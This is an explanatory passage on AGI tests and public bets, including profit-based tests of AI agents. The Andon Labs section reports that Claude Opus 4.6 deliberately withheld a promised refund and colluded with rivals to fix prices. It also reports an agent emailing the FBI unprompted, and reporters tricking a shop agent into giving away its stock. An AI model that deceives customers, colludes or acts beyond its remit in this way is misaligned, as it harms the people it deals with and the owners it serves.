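The three-of-five rule already reduces the problem, since an AI could skip the cooking and still win. Marcus in effect accepted the objection in the later bet, when he and Brundage left out physical tasks, partly so that the result would not depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

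### Whether people could pass

The other common complaint, that Marcus demands more of machines than people can manage, is right about code. Steve McConnell's programming manual *Code Complete* puts the industry average at 1 to 25 errors per 1,000 lines of delivered software, so a typical 10,000-line program would contain 10 to 250. People can do far better, but at great expense. According to a 1996 Fast Company article, the last three versions of the space shuttle's flight software, each 420,000 lines long, had one error apiece. That took a team of 260 people, rather than one programmer working with a non-expert client.

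Marcus has an answer in his definition of AGI, which requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, said he was happy with that definition. If human reliability is the standard, "bug-free" should mean about as few bugs as a competent professional team would leave. That is a sensible test, but the item's actual wording is stricter.

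The same issue arose with films in the comments on the 2024 bet. One reader described friends who had seen *The Sound of Music* many times and still disagreed about how sympathetic the Baroness is meant to be to the Nazis. Marcus and Brundage had given the judges broad discretion, and one of the two replied that they weren't "expecting machines to be magic". A great answer to an ambiguous question would admit the ambiguity and give the considerations on each side.

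Another commenter had the opposite worry, that the bet's standard for reliability is too low. An AI system could produce one legal brief without an invented case by luck, and the terms don't specify how many briefs the judges must read. Comparing error rates would address both complaints. The judges could give the same 20 assignments to an AI system and to professionals, have the same reviewers examine all the work, and pass the system if it made no more mistakes than the professionals did.

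That would not help with the tasks that hardly anyone can do. Marcus and Brundage say that four of the ten push the limits of the most proficient humans. Passing eight means passing at least two of those four, which almost nobody alive could do. They reasonably call eight passes "strong evidence" of generality, but seven would be strong evidence too. Marcus could win the bet against a system that reads, argues and programs better than nearly everyone.

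## Other public wagers and how they were judged

Marcus and Brundage's bet won't have a result until at least 2028, but public betting on AI began long before theirs. Scott Alexander won a bet about AI-generated pictures in 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky won one about mathematics that summer. Bryan Caplan expects to lose his bet about economics exams. The oldest of these wagers, between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, could end without anyone running the test it depends on.

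### Kurzweil and Kapor on the Turing test

*Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) was the first wager on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's website for bets about the distant future. Kapor, a software entrepreneur, predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Kurzweil bet that one would. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

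KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the bet's rules. A committee of three runs the test. Each bettor or his nominee takes one seat, and those two members choose a third who holds a middle position. The committee picks three judges and three human foils, who compete with the machine and whom the judges must not know. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours each, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews.

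The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the human foils. The ranking is the harder part. If the judges could not tell the machine from the people, ranked all four at random, and called only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, the machine would pass a trial about 56 per cent of the time.

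A session consists of at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many of them the computer must pass. A perfect imitator would pass at least one of three trials about 92 per cent of the time, but all three only 18 per cent of the time. The committee would have to choose between these standards, and since two of its members represent the bettors, the third would probably decide.

The rules also define a human as a biological person whose intelligence has had no help from machines, including an external computer. This sensibly stops a judge or foil from consulting a chatbot during an interview. Read strictly, it might also exclude people who use one all day at work, which may leave few people eligible by 2029.

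The worst gap is that nobody has to hold the test. Kurzweil, the committee's members and the Long Now Foundation "may" call a session, and a bettor or committee member who calls one before the final session must arrange its funding. KurzweilAI mentions a final session in 2029 but makes nobody responsible for calling it. Kapor wins if no computer has passed by the end of that year, even if none has taken the test.

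No session appears to be planned as of early December 2026, so the bet is open. In early 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* page gave a 63 per cent chance that AI would pass this version by the deadline. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil rejected the Eugene Goostman result and expected a long period of dubious claims. Machines have since done far better than Goostman, but Kurzweil still needs someone to organise the interviews.

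### Caplan and Barnett on economics exams

Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, thought enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria in January 2023, when ChatGPT had just earned a D on his labour economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, he set out a $500 wager with Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI. By 30 January 2029, Caplan himself will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each. Barnett wins if it earns an A or A-minus on at least five.

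GPT-4 came out two months later and took the same midterm. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100. An A required 60, and only three students had done better. He wondered whether the model had learned the answers from his blog, so he tried an exam he had never discussed online. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports a score of 74 out of 90, the highest in the class.

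Caplan did not concede, because he thought he still had a 10 to 15 per cent chance of winning by luck. His estimate fits an AI that earns an A on nine exams in ten, which would miss the target of five out of six about 11 per cent of the time if its results on different exams were independent. In The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), he said he expected to lose, though he had won all 23 of his bets that had come due. By early 2025 Manifold traders gave him a 7 per cent chance of winning.

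He doesn't appear to have run the six exams or paid Barnett, so the bet is formally open. Models have improved so much since GPT-4 that Barnett will almost certainly win.

An obvious objection to the bet is that Caplan, one of the bettors, marks the exams. He seems to have marked GPT-4 fairly, but his comments show how much discretion he has. One question asked for a supply-and-demand diagram. GPT-4 could not draw one, so it described the diagram in words, and Caplan gave the answer 17 out of 20. He nearly took off two more points because it left out employers and investors, but then noticed that the question hadn't asked about them. Losing two points would not have changed GPT-4's grade, since it scored 73, but it would have dropped a paper with 61 below an A.

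Barnett also marked the first exam, imitating Caplan's strictness. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he agreed with Caplan's grade but was not yet sure that the model could win the bet. If Barnett thinks Caplan has marked an exam unfairly, he can appeal to Alex Tabarrok, another economist, who can replace the whole exam with an earlier one but cannot correct a mark. It would be better to mix the AI's paper in with the students' and have someone else mark them all without knowing which was the AI's.

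### Alexander on image composition

In June 2022 Alexander, a blogger, bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI would learn to combine the parts of a picture as instructed. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had just appeared. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected somewhat better models to fix this, but Vitor thought a fix would require an understanding of the world that such systems lacked.

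*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the full terms of Alexander's bet. On 1 June 2025, the image model Alexander chose as the best would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts. One prompt asked for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, and another for a woman with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, for three or more prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct "in every particular". If the two bettors disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

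Three months into the three-year bet, Alexander thought he had already won. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he presented pictures from Google's Imagen and counted three prompts as correct. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI asked his staff to check. They accepted only the cat in a top hat. In the other two, the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the red basketball was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait out the three years.

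Forecasters then made a similar mistake, giving a 90 per cent chance on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) that a model would satisfy Chen during 2023. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen again found the basketballs too orange in most pictures, and the best model passed only two prompts. In late 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* gave Google's newer model four out of five, while Alexander gave three out of five to a related set of its pictures.

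| Date | Model | Prompts passed, and who counted |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander), 1 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Surge AI) |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander), 4 (a reader) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 (Alexander, with Gwern's agreement) |

GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, produced all five scenes on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, accepting the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. With a judge named in advance, the final decision was quick.

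The terms still left room for luck, because one good picture in ten was enough. A model that drew each scene correctly 10 per cent of the time would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten tries, and about a 77 per cent chance of winning the bet. With one picture per prompt, its chance of winning would have been less than 1 per cent. Alexander later suspected that the earlier models had got some scenes right by coincidence. GPT-4o would have won under the one-picture rule too.

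In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the bet's specific terms but denied that this showed AI had mastered composition. Five prompts are a small sample, and GPT-4o still made mistakes when Alexander tried a harder one, which asked for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a ball and reading a newspaper, with a raven on its shoulder.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Mathematical Olympiad

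Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded a disagreement with Yudkowsky, another researcher on the dangers of AI, about whether an AI would earn gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) from 2022 to 2025. School students at the Olympiad attempt six problems over two days, in sessions of four and a half hours, and about 8 per cent of them win gold. Christiano put the chance that an AI would do so below 8 per cent. Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16.

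Yudkowsky and Christiano staked no money. The winner would gain what Christiano called epistemic credit, meaning that people should trust his forecasts a little more. Yudkowsky had put the probability of an AI winning gold at twice Christiano's figure, so a reader who had trusted them equally should have trusted Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano once an AI won. If no AI had won gold, the reader should have moved only to about 52 to 48 in Christiano's favour. Christiano warned against taking such arithmetic too seriously, since neither had thought about the question for long.

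Christiano and Yudkowsky took the conditions for their bet from an existing competition, the IMO Grand Challenge, except that Yudkowsky did not want to require the AI to be open source. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems solved four problems and reached the silver-medal standard, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language and the computing took two to three days. Traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* then argued about whether the conditions allowed a newer model to qualify by solving the 2024 problems after the contest. Christiano answered that he would judge only the 2025 contest, because the AI had to exist before the Olympiad took place.

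Before that contest he posted a long list of what he would accept as evidence:

- a proof in ordinary language or in any formal system, with no partial credit
- a maximum of four and a half hours for each day's problems
- software, settings and computers chosen before the problems came out
- marking by the AI company itself, provided that the result looked defensible

He also ruled out making a hundred full attempts and reporting the best, but a system could try a hundred approaches within the time limit as long as it chose its own final answer.

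In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five International Mathematical Olympiad problems, for 35 points out of 42. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the Olympiad's coordinators marked Google's answers by the same criteria as the students'. The coordinators did not check the system itself, so the public has only Google's word on how long the system ran. OpenAI's result had even less outside confirmation, and its announcement, which Willison quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, concerned an unreleased model. But two similar results in one week were hard to dismiss. Christiano conceded, and the item is met.

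Outside tools could easily have made the wager harder to judge, but according to Willison, neither model used tools or the internet. Christiano's conditions would have allowed a formal proof system, although students can't bring one into the exam. Google also gave Gemini a collection of good solutions to other problems and added general hints about Olympiad problems to its instructions, and the conditions didn't address either kind of help. Students study old solutions too, but they can't take written hints into the exam.

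Christiano did better with a separate prediction, which gave AI less than a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem at any of the four Olympiads. Every model failed problem 6 in 2025, according to *hurtling through 2026*, and AI solved the hardest problem a year later. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond anything a system had managed. The medal therefore depended partly on which problems the organisers set, and it was weaker evidence of sudden progress than the headlines suggested.

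### Odds and beliefs

Unequal stakes indicate something about what each bettor believes. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a wager on whether AI will dramatically change the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, receives $5,000 if it does and pays $1,000 if it doesn't.

Let *p* be the probability that Karnofsky wins. He breaks even when his expected gain equals his expected loss:

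5,000 × *p* = 1,000 × (1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 1,000 ÷ 6,000, or about 17 per cent. In general, a bettor's break-even probability is their own stake divided by the two stakes combined. Karnofsky should accept if he thinks the chance is above 17 per cent, and Caplan should accept if he thinks it is below. The bet alone can't show whether Karnofsky puts the chance at 20 per cent or 90 per cent.

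The terms of a bet can shift the break-even point. Caplan also judges the Karnofsky bet. If Karnofsky expected Caplan to recognise a genuine win only four times in five, he would need to put the chance of a genuine win at about 21 per cent to break even. In the exam bet, Barnett paid his $500 in advance and is due $500 if he wins, but the terms do not specify whether he also gets his first payment back. If he doesn't, winning would only recover his own money.

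A small stake that goes to charity is even weaker evidence of what a bettor believes. Suppose two people bet $1,000 each, and the winner's favourite charity receives all $2,000. One of them knows he will lose, but he thinks his opponent's charity does 80 per cent as much good per dollar as his own. By his reckoning, losing the bet does as much good as giving $1,600 to his own charity, and without the bet he would have given it only $1,000. He should therefore take the bet even though he knows he will lose, provided his opponent would not have donated anyway.

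Reputation also makes bets harder to interpret. Readers of Econlib (2016) debated whether Caplan's "trivial sums" meant anything. One argued that the real penalty for losing was public embarrassment, and another replied that Caplan had taken an oath not to shame people he beat. Embarrassment can also lead people to make bad bets. One reader thought the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who lost a famous wager on metal prices to the economist Julian Simon, would happily accept an expected loss of $10,000 for a 10 per cent chance of a win that would save his reputation. Christiano and Yudkowsky revealed more by publishing their probabilities, although only their reputations kept them honest.

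### Terms for a better wager

In an invented example, Anna bets Ben that by the end of 2028 an AI system will translate Polish short stories into English as well as a professional. They could write the terms like this:

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | One AI system translates at least four of five stories as well as a named professional translator |
| Evidence | The judge picks five stories published after Anna has chosen the system |
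| Attempts | The system submits one translation of each story |
| Tools | It may use dictionaries and web search, and no person may help it |
| Judge | A named editor with no stake compares the translations without knowing who made them; a named deputy replaces the editor if necessary |
| Running the test | Anna organises it by 1 October 2028, and both bettors pay half the cost |
| If nobody runs it | The judge decides from public evidence, or returns the stakes if there is too little |
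| Stakes | Anna puts up $3,000 and Ben $1,000, a third party holds the money, and both publish their own probabilities |
| Changes | Both bettors agree to them in writing before Anna chooses the system |

At these stakes, Anna breaks even at 75 per cent. The third party could matter for a bet that runs for years, since the loser may be unable or unwilling to pay. Caplan avoided this problem in a bet with Yudkowsky on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2030. He told The Guardian that he had paid Yudkowsky in advance, because he would not be able to pay if he lost.

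Naming a judge takes almost no effort. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed beforehand to settle any dispute over another Olympiad wager. Anna and Ben should also ask their editor to judge a few translations by a current AI system before they sign. When Surge AI first checked the Imagen pictures, a disagreement emerged about what counted as a red ball, which Alexander and Vitor could have settled at the start with a trial run.

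## Profit as a test of AGI

Alexander's bet on AI pictures led to arguments about whether a ball was red. A profit test seems to avoid such arguments, since anyone can check a bank balance. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million. OpenAI defined AGI in terms of paid work and included the term in a contract with Microsoft that reportedly set a threshold of $100 billion in profit.

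### Suleyman's modern Turing test

In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) argued that language models had almost passed Turing's test, and that this revealed little about what they could achieve in the world. He proposed instead instructing an AI to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months" with a $100,000 investment. The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and delivery firms, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People could still approve some decisions, open the bank account and sign documents.

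Suleyman chose business because most of the world's economic activity takes place through screens that an AI could use. He thought a system that passed could do much of what a company does, with a small team of managers checking its work, and could also help win elections or take over a rival's computers. He called this level of ability "artificial capable intelligence" and placed it between the AI of 2023 and AGI, so his test is meant as a warning, not as proof that AGI has arrived. He thought a pass could be as little as two years away, and that developers should probably pause before releasing such a system.

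The instruction is ambiguous, because a shop that sells $1 million worth of goods has "made" $1 million in one sense, even if the goods cost it $1,050,000. In January 2026, Suleyman asked instead whether an agent could take $100,000 and "legally turn it into $1 million" (Agarwal, 2026). This wording makes clear that the money has to grow tenfold, and it rules out fraud, but it doesn't mention the retail platform or the deadline.

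The deadline matters because, as Hackaday (2023) objected to the original test, a spreadsheet for picking mutual funds could earn the million given enough time. At a return of 7 per cent a year, that would take about 34 years. Hackaday added that most people would fail the test too.

### A simulated vending machine

Nobody appears to have run Suleyman's test at full scale. The closest experiments come from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how well AI can run businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes its first, a simulation in which a language model receives $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The model finds wholesalers, orders stock by email and sets prices. A second AI program plays a human helper who fills the machine and collects the cash. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales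 from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the choice of products.

The score is the final cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock. Each model had five attempts of up to 2,000 messages, and one person who knew nothing about the simulation played once, for five hours.

| Player | Average final net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
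| Human | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The person got through only 67 simulated days, while Sonnet kept selling for 102 on average, so part of Sonnet's lead came from having more time.

Every step in the simulation is easy, and the models mostly failed because they could not recover from small mistakes. In a typical failure, a supplier gave an expected delivery date and the model tried to restock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. A person would have tried again later in the day. In one run, Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee continued, it emailed the FBI to report a cybercrime. Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 with one second's notice.

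Backlund and Petersson suspected the models were running out of memory, but sales usually stopped well after the memory had filled. In a separate trial, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than a smaller one.

Newer models do far better. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a successor, Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year and has an "Arena" version in which several agents compete. Each model starts with $500. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500 in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, far more than either model made.

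### Anthropic's office shop

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs moved from simulation to a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment they called Project Vend. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small fridge and some baskets of snacks under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

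Besides habitually giving discounts, Claudius made other mistakes. After an employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal, Claudius bought a batch of cubes and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it didn't accept. For a time it told customers to send their payments to an account that didn't exist. It also promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

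Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. It had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and had given Claudius better software for tracking customers, stock and costs. The business had expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were also willing to agree a fixed price for future onion purchases, until somebody pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

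Another machine went to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters set out to trick it. They talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* adds that it gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish. Anthropic's employees had teased Claudius too, but the newsroom experiment shows that determined customers could quickly ruin a business that usually at least broke even.

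### The shop on Union Street

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real boutique in San Francisco, with an AI manager called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's strongest model even then.

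The amount the shop lost is widely misreported. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, citing the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, reports that just under $62,000 of the $100,000 remained, which makes the loss about $38,000. A reporter from the news site SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, saw a balance of about $60,000 on the shop's screens a month later, which fits Schäfer's account. Huxiu instead reports $62,000 as the amount lost in four months.

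In those four months the shop took in about $25,000 from some 800 sales and ran up about $26,000 in AI costs. These figures suggest the real loss was larger than $38,000. If the budget fell by $38,000 while $25,000 came in, the shop spent about $63,000. The AI bill and four months' rent would account for $56,000 of that, leaving only $7,000 for stock, decoration and wages. Andon Labs is therefore probably paying some costs separately.

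Most of Luna's mistakes were failures of ordinary retail judgement. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes an unmarked shopfront, a haphazard range of goods and far too many candles. According to Schäfer, Luna's plan was for customers to ask for each price by telephone, but the staff put price tags on the goods anyway. Luna also charged $48 for a book labelled $25. When SFGate's reporter picked up an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna said the shop didn't sell lollipops.

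Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan reports that Luna recommended firing the worker only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and that people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human manager would probably have acted much sooner.

A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that the shop has since switched Luna to Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026. It is too early to know whether this will make the shop profitable. A Stockholm café managed by an AI called Mona was still struggling in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that the AI often cost as much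 as the day's takings or more.

### Why profit is a noisy measure

The clearest problem is that an agent can pass by luck. An agent with no skill that stakes its whole $100,000 on a fair gamble for $1 million or nothing will win one time in ten. If ten such agents try, at least one will probably succeed, and its owner will be the one who publicizes the result. Repeated attempts also make a lucky success likely in Alexander's bet, which allows ten pictures per prompt. Suleyman's retail platform rules out casinos, but an agent can still gamble in much the same way by spending all its money on one fashionable product.

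Repeated runs can separate skill from luck. The table compares the gambler with a skilled agent that succeeds half the time.

| Runs | Successes required | Gambler passes | Skilled agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 3% | 50% |
| 8 | 3 | 4% | 86% |
| 12 | 4 | 3% | 93% |

Eight runs would be enough for a reasonable test, but they would need $800,000 in starting capital. The runs would also have to be independent, and eight copies of one model might all choose the same product. Simulations are cheap to repeat, which makes them more useful than they look, but five runs are still few. In Vending-Bench, four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's runs failed within days without a sale and the fifth did well, so its average of $572 doesn't describe any of them.

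Starting capital distorts the result too. Opus 4.6 turned $500 into $8,000, a sixteenfold gain and well above the tenfold gain Suleyman asks for, but a single vending machine could never make use of $100,000. A large budget can also hide failure. At its early rate of loss, Andon Market could stay open for almost a year, while a shopkeeper with $30,000 in savings would have closed within four months.

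It can also be hard to tell whose work earned the money. In Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, Petersson says Andon Labs helped Luna with the lease and legal matters such as permits. Suleyman's rules allow this kind of help. But one of the shop's clerks told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store", and a profit earned that way would come partly from his work.

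An AI can also make money by being famous. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a large social media following. Someone else then created a joke cryptocurrency, the chatbot promoted it, and admirers sent the chatbot coins until its holdings were worth more than $1 million. Truth Terminal reached Suleyman's target within months, starting with half his budget and without designing a product or negotiating with a supplier.

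Finally, a model can increase its profit by being dishonest. When Andon Labs examined how Opus 4.6 had earned its record score, it found that the model had promised a customer a refund and deliberately not sent it. In the Arena, the model had arranged with its competitors to keep prices high. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. Suleyman's word "legally" would exclude a price-fixing cartel only if somebody read the agent's correspondence as well as its accounts, so the test still needs a judge.

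*AutoVend* makes a related criticism, that a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Some newer benchmarks therefore trace gains and losses to particular decisions. Doing the same for Luna would help show whether the losses came from bad stock, high prices or the cost of the AI itself. If the same model cost a tenth as much to run, the shop's results would improve greatly without any change in the manager's ability.

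No AI is publicly known to have passed Suleyman's test by building a retail business that made $1 million from $100,000 in a few months, and his two-year estimate ran out in July 2025. Models have improved greatly at running simulated businesses, and a success could come soon, perhaps from someone using Pion, a platform for AI-run companies that Andon Labs announced in September 2026. The first success will be weak evidence unless the business's owner also discloses how many attempts failed.

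### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition resembles Nilsson's employment test, but it is stricter because machines must outperform people, while Nilsson asked only for acceptable work. It is also more lenient because they must do so for most work rather than all of it.

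The charter doesn't specify whether "most" means most occupations, hours or wages, which matters as much here as in Nilsson's employment test. It also doesn't exclude physical work, so the definition is open for the same reason as Nilsson's test. If the definition covers only work at a computer, it is disputed, like Nilsson's.

Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, objects to the definition. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Childcare, for example, counts when a nanny is paid to do it but not when a parent does it for free. As with a list of current jobs, a machine's success can also lower its score. If AI made translation almost free, translation would become a smaller share of economically valuable work.

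### The Microsoft clause

OpenAI's definition mattered more than most because a commercial deal came to depend on it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and a reported $10 billion more in 2023, in exchange for rights to use and sell its technology. Those rights covered only technology that came before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. The exclusion was meant to keep something as important as AGI from becoming one company's property.

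Under this arrangement, OpenAI could free itself from Microsoft, its largest investor, by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would gain from a late declaration or none. Because the companies' interests conflicted, a vague definition of AGI made a dispute more likely.

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial threshold in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in total profits, the maximum its earliest investors were entitled to. Profit is easier to check than general intelligence, but it measures something else. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising. A laboratory that built a machine equal to any person and gave it away would never reach the threshold. Because the reported wording was "can generate", the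 companies could still have argued about a forecast of future profits.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms twice in the next two years. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured, and Microsoft received a stake of about 27 per cent. From then on, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. A declaration would also have less effect, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if AGI was declared before then. According to Huxiu, the companies said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the definition and the procedure had not changed, but two months later they removed the trigger altogether.

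| Terms | Who decides that AGI has arrived | What the decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft gets no rights to the AGI technology |
| From 2023, as reported | OpenAI's board, with a threshold of about $100 billion in profits | The same |
| From October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Microsoft's share of revenue ends, as do its rights to research methods if they have not already expired in 2030 |
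| From April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing; Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 and its share of revenue to 2030 |

The clause is the clearest case of a lapsed criterion among the well-known tests of AGI. It had a procedure, a panel and large sums of money behind it, which most lists lack, and the companies dropped it before anyone had used it. Huxiu is right that the sequence of events doesn't establish a motive. Fixed dates are easier to plan around than a term whose meaning two companies might have to dispute in court.

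### The "AGI era"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than five months after the change. At the press briefing, OpenAI president Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

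His colleagues gave other answers. Huxiu reports that a week earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told *Time* magazine that the company was not quite at AGI, but would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, put the company 80 per cent of the way there. According to Information Age, Altman also said on a podcast that AGI was "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". His criticism is reasonable, though OpenAI did as much as any company to use the term in its marketing.

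Brockman's main evidence was that Astra can operate a computer, often moving through spreadsheets, forms and web pages faster than any person. This work is economically valuable, but the charter's definition covers more than computer use. To show that Astra met it, OpenAI would have had to compare Astra with people across most of the economy, and Brockman offered no such comparison.

Outside experts were sceptical, though some of their objections were stronger than others. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, promised to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Someone probably can, but Walsh was judging Astra by the full range of human mental abilities. The charter's standard is easier to meet, because a system could fail at a children's game and still outperform adults at most paid work.

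Johnson didn't think Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition or measure was stable enough to judge it by. That is an equally good reason to reject Brockman's claim and any confident denial of it.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports independent researchers' complaint that Astra's record scores owed much to heavily optimised prompts. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose puzzle games were the source of one of the most striking scores, saw "meaningful progress" in Astra but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

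Under the October 2025 terms, the expert panel would have had to review any formal declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would have depended on its decision. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September 2026, no one was required to verify his claim.

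## Definitions that grade AI instead of passing or failing it

Greg Brockman's remark about an "AGI era" revived the yes-or-no argument over whether AGI had arrived. In March 2026, a podcaster had earlier asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, how soon AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion, and Huang replied that "we've achieved AGI". Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reports that later in the same interview Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. The two answers are compatible, because Nvidia is a far harder company to build, but labeling AI only "AGI" or "not AGI" leaves out that difference in difficulty.

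Since 2023, several groups have proposed scales and profiles instead of pass-or-fail tests. A scale can show progress that a single threshold misses, since a system that goes from 25% to 50% of the threshold fails both times. A profile scores each ability separately, which suits today's systems because they are much better at some things than others.

### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions, including Suleyman's and Marcus's, and proposed a series of levels up to and beyond AGI. It took the idea from the standard levels of driving automation, which gave engineers and lawmakers a shared vocabulary for self-driving cars. The scheme rates performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) separately from generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do).

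| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
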